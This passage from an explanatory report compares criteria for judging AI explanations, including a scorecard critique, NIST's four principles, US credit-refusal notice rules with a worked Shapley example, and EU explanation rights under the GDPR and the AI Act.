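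Language models average 0.4 points higher than transformers across all five criteria, but score lower if we leave out accessibility. They lead by 4 points on accessibility, which adds 0.8 to their average lead. The ranking therefore depends on whether we count ease of access as a quality of an explanation or as part of the resources needed to produce it.

The comparison is odd because large language models are themselves transformers. The ratings differ because Novack considers attention maps for transformers and chains of thought for language models. A developer could use both kinds of explanation on the same model, so the scorecard is rating methods of explaining a model rather than types of model.

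### How far to trust the ratings

Novack gives a short reason for each rating but reports no experiment, so the ratings are his own judgements. Some agree with the evidence. For example, he rates language models 5 for comprehensibility and 2 for faithfulness, and the tests of their explanations found that fluent text was often inaccurate.

The consistency ratings are harder to interpret. Novack defines consistency as similar inputs leading to similar explanations, but his reasons for the ratings mostly concern other properties. He gives nearest neighbours a 5 because identical inputs always get identical explanations, which concerns agreement across reruns. He gives transformers a 3 because their explanations vary with training, which has more to do with agreement across retrained models. A lender can't tell from either rating whether two applicants with similar records would get similar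 explanations.

The monitored language model's score of 5 for optimization clarity also seems too high. Novack justifies it by saying that engineers can see which examples shape the model's behaviour, but the monitor only finds similar earlier examples. Koh and Liang's images of sevens showed that similar examples need not have caused the output.

### Averages and minimum scores

An average lets a high rating on one criterion make up for a low rating on another. Suppose a chatbot's explanations are false and useless for debugging, but easy to read, stable and cheap to produce. If they rate 1 on each of the first two criteria and 5 on each of the other three, they average 3.4, the same as Novack's score for neural networks.

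Measured scores can produce the same problem. In Kim and colleagues' game benchmark, averaging faithfulness, informativeness and fluency would give the language model without tools 0.66 and the raw outputs of the explanation tools only 0.25, even though the raw outputs were slightly more faithful.

Averaging scores makes sense when one quality can substitute for another. For example, a company might reasonably accept a slower method if its explanations are easier to read. But readability can't substitute for accuracy, and it can make an inaccurate explanation more harmful, because readers are more likely to understand and act on the false reason.

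The alternative is to require a minimum score on each criterion. With a minimum of 3 on each of the four criteria used here, nearest neighbours, neural networks and monitored language models pass. Transformers fail only on comprehensibility, and unmonitored language models fail on the other three criteria. A developer can see from these results what to improve, which averages of 2.6 and 3.0 do not show.

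Novack's own advice fits minimum scores better than a single average. He recommends balancing the criteria according to the use, with high faithfulness and consistency for a healthcare model. In the SCORE version, he separates the criteria for whether people can trust an explanation (Sound and Consistent) from those for whether it helps them make decisions (the other three). An overall average hides the difference between these groups: language models average 1.5 on the trust criteria and 4.0 on the rest, while transformers average 3.0 and 2.3.

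Minimum scores have drawbacks too. Somebody has to choose the thresholds, and when the ratings are personal judgements, a system can fail because one rater chose 2 instead of 3. A consistency threshold could also reject accurate explanations, such as different reasons for the lender's two similar applicants. The most sensible approach is probably to set minimum scores for accuracy and comprehensibility based on how the system will be used, and treat low consistency as a reason to investigate. An average can then help choose among the systems that pass.

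A geometric mean, which multiplies the five ratings and takes the fifth root, is a compromise that penalises low ratings more heavily. It still puts language models slightly ahead of transformers, at 2.5 to 2.4, even though language models are rated 2 for faithfulness.

### The four principles of the US standards institute

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that works on measurement and standards, published its own list after a public workshop and comment period. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose these principles for any system that is meant to be explainable:

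| Principle | Requirement | Closest term here |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. | none |
| Meaningful | The intended recipients understand the explanation. | comprehensibility |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works. | accuracy |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. | none |

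NIST's list covers two of the four criteria. Like this report, it also separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision.

Phillips and colleagues do not list consistency as a separate principle, but they mention tests of whether similar inputs get similar explanations as ways to measure explanation accuracy. An evaluator who used the tests this way could wrongly mark down the gradients for the lender's two applicants, which are both accurate but very different from each other.

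Traceability is also missing, as it is from the FDA researchers' criteria for medical imaging. Phillips and colleagues discuss debugging only as a reason people may want a longer, more technical explanation.

The four criteria don't cover the principle of knowledge limits. In NIST's example, a program that identifies bird species is given a photograph of an apple. It should report that it can't find a bird rather than name the most likely species. A lender could have a similar problem if it fitted its model only to people with salaries and then used it on a self-employed applicant. "Irregular income" might explain a refusal accurately and clearly, but the lender would have no good basis for relying on the model. Phillips and colleagues found little work on how to evaluate whether systems recognise such limits.

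NIST accepts that accuracy and comprehensibility can conflict. The warning "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" doesn't explain why forecasters expect a tornado, but its brevity is appropriate because people need to understand it quickly. Engineers debugging a system need much more detail. NIST therefore leaves the required level of detail flexible, but it doesn't specify when a short explanation becomes misleading, as "debt" was for applicant 1.

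Phillips and colleagues also reviewed research on how well people meet the same principles. They concluded that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable, and that juries often misunderstand forensic scientists' explanations. A loan officer's stated reasons are therefore not a safe standard for judging a model's explanations. The principles include no required tests or passing scores, so a company can claim to follow them without measuring anything.

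### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had a legal duty to explain credit refusals since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A rule called Regulation B sets out the details. A lender must state the principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so it isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low.

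Shanklin and colleagues read this as requiring accuracy. According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender may not leave out any principal reason. If both of applicant 1's scores count as principal reasons, a notice that gave only "debt" would break this rule.

The law requires less for comprehensibility. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice to applicant 1 that listed "debt" and "missed payments" could satisfy the rule without telling him that he must improve both to get the loan.

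Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, because lenders who have to give their reasons are less likely to use forbidden ones. The notices should also help people improve their applications and correct errors in their records, which is a form of traceability. These rules don't require lenders to give similar applicants similar reasons.

#### How one bank's procedure picks the reasons

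The official interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed one at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe the procedure, it has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history.
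2. Choose a reference, which is the profile of an applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors using Baseline Shapley, a version of the Shapley value in which each factor switches from the reference value to the refused applicant's value.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Nair and colleagues prefer Baseline Shapley to local approximations such as LIME because the refused and approved applicants may be far apart, and a model fitted near one may describe the difference between them badly.

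The calculation for applicant 1 requires only four runs of the model. Suppose the reference is an approved applicant who scores 0.7 for both debt and missed payments:

| Debt | Missed payments | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (applicant) | 0.9 (applicant) | 1.0 |
| 0.7 (reference) | 0.9 (applicant) | 0.9 |
| 1.0 (applicant) | 0.7 (reference) | 1.0 |
| 0.7 (reference) | 0.7 (reference) | 0.7 |

- share of debt = ½ × [(1.0 − 0.9) + (1.0 − 0.7)] = 0.2
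- share of missed payments = ½ × [(1.0 − 1.0) + (0.9 − 0.7)] = 0.1

The shares add up to 0.3, the difference in risk between the two applicants, and the notice would list debt first. (Nair and colleagues usually divide the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, because models are often simpler on that scale.)

Each extra factor doubles the number of runs, so ten factors require 1,024. If the model combines factors only in pairs, and the bank can run each pair's part separately, 180 runs are enough, four for each of the 45 pairs.

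#### Choosing the reference

Debt accounts for 55% of applicant 1's risk when the reference is zero debt and no missed payments, and for two-thirds of the difference in risk when the reference is the approved applicant. Debt is the main reason in both cases, but for other applicants the choice of reference can change the main reason.

Nair and colleagues list several options. Common practice is to choose very favourable values for every factor, but they think percentiles such as the median are arguably more reasonable. Another option is the approved profile closest to the applicant, which would show the smallest change that leads to approval. A bank could also restrict the search to factors the applicant can realistically change.

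Shanklin and colleagues see good reasons to choose a reference close to the approval line. The notice should explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and applicants who want to improve need to know where they fell short of the standard. One method suggested in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of each predictor.

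The law doesn't require this choice, because the official interpretation also suggests a comparison with all applicants. A reference near the approval line also doesn't settle which reason comes first. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a simulated applicant who had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards.

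When the applicant was compared with a broad group who had only just passed, delinquency contributed most to the applicant's worse score. When the same applicant, scored by the same model, was compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more similar, revolving credit contributed most, because those applicants used only 27% of their revolving credit on average.

Both explanations can be accurate, since they answer different questions. The narrower comparison explains why the lender refused this applicant while approving others who had also fallen behind on payments. But lenders should set the comparison group in advance, as they should the explanation method, and record why they chose that group.

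Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish the reasons for a refusal from evidence about whether the applicant will default. Suppose people with otherwise the same record default 10% of the time, and information about revolving credit raises the estimate for this applicant to 20%, multiplying the odds of default by 2.25. This helps a credit analyst judge the risk, but it doesn't show how the model calculated its score. The notice has to report what the model did, and a model can give revolving credit a lot of weight even when it adds little to what the payment history already shows.

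#### When two factors matter only together

Shanklin and colleagues think a harder question remains open, which is how to treat factors whose effects depend on each other. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency and recent credit inquiries each have their own effect:

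| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, because they have the largest shares. But correcting credit use alone would help more than correcting either of those. If the applicant is 3.5 above the approval line, correcting credit use alone would be enough to get the loan, while correcting delinquency alone would not. If the figure for credit use is a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

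Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If a model applies a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor. It would attribute nothing to Applicant 1's missed payments for a similar reason.

Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. Dividing the joint effect avoids counting it twice, but the law doesn't define principal reasons as the factors with the largest shares. The Shapley ranking is harder to justify in cases like this one if the purpose is to help applicants find errors and important weaknesses.

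A longer notice would avoid the problem in the example. The official interpretation allows four reasons, though it suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. For models with more factors, a lender could also correct the factors one at a time and in pairs, rerun the model, and check whether the notice omits a change that would have led to approval.

#### The consumer bureau's withdrawn guidance

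The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, issued circulars on complex models in 2022 and 2023. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. As Shanklin and colleagues summarise the two circulars, the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to such decisions.

The bureau withdrew both circulars in 2025. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* gives 12 May 2025 as the date for the 2022 circular, one of 67 guidance documents withdrawn together. The withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, a notice from the SBA Office of Advocacy, a US government office for small businesses.

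The bureau then changed Regulation B itself. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule in force since 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", which covered lending policies that disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally. Shanklin and colleagues report that the rule kept the duty to send notices and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected trait.

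Lenders therefore still have to give accurate reasons, whatever kind of model they use, because the Act, the regulation and its official interpretation require it. However, the bureau's explicit statement that a complicated model is no excuse no longer applies.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions such a right only in a recital, which is part of its non-binding introductory text.

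The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated their credit as too poor. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

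This ruling requires an explanation to be both accurate and comprehensible. The agency must describe the procedure it applied to this person, so a plausible account of how credit scores usually work isn't enough. It also can't simply send a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, which few customers would understand.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it can help people trace a refusal to a mistake in their records. But the agency would have to choose the changes carefully. Applicant 1, for example, would need to see the effect of lowering both his scores, not only his debt.

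Companies may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. NIST raised a similar concern, that someone could combine several explanations to work out how a system operates. The court ruled that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. National law can't exclude the right in every case that involves a trade secret.

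The GDPR right covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a lender might argue that it does not apply because an employee made the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had narrowed this gap by ruling that calculating a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act goes further because it also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already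 provide it.

It also covers only the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk. These include assessing people's creditworthiness, but not software that counts as high-risk because it is part of a medical device. A patient whose scan was read by such software would therefore need to rely on other law.

The start date of Article 86 has become less clear. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the uses in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027.

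Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it has arguably applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that it has no effect until the rules for those systems apply in December 2027. Until then, the GDPR gives applicants a firmer basis for seeking an explanation of an automated refusal.
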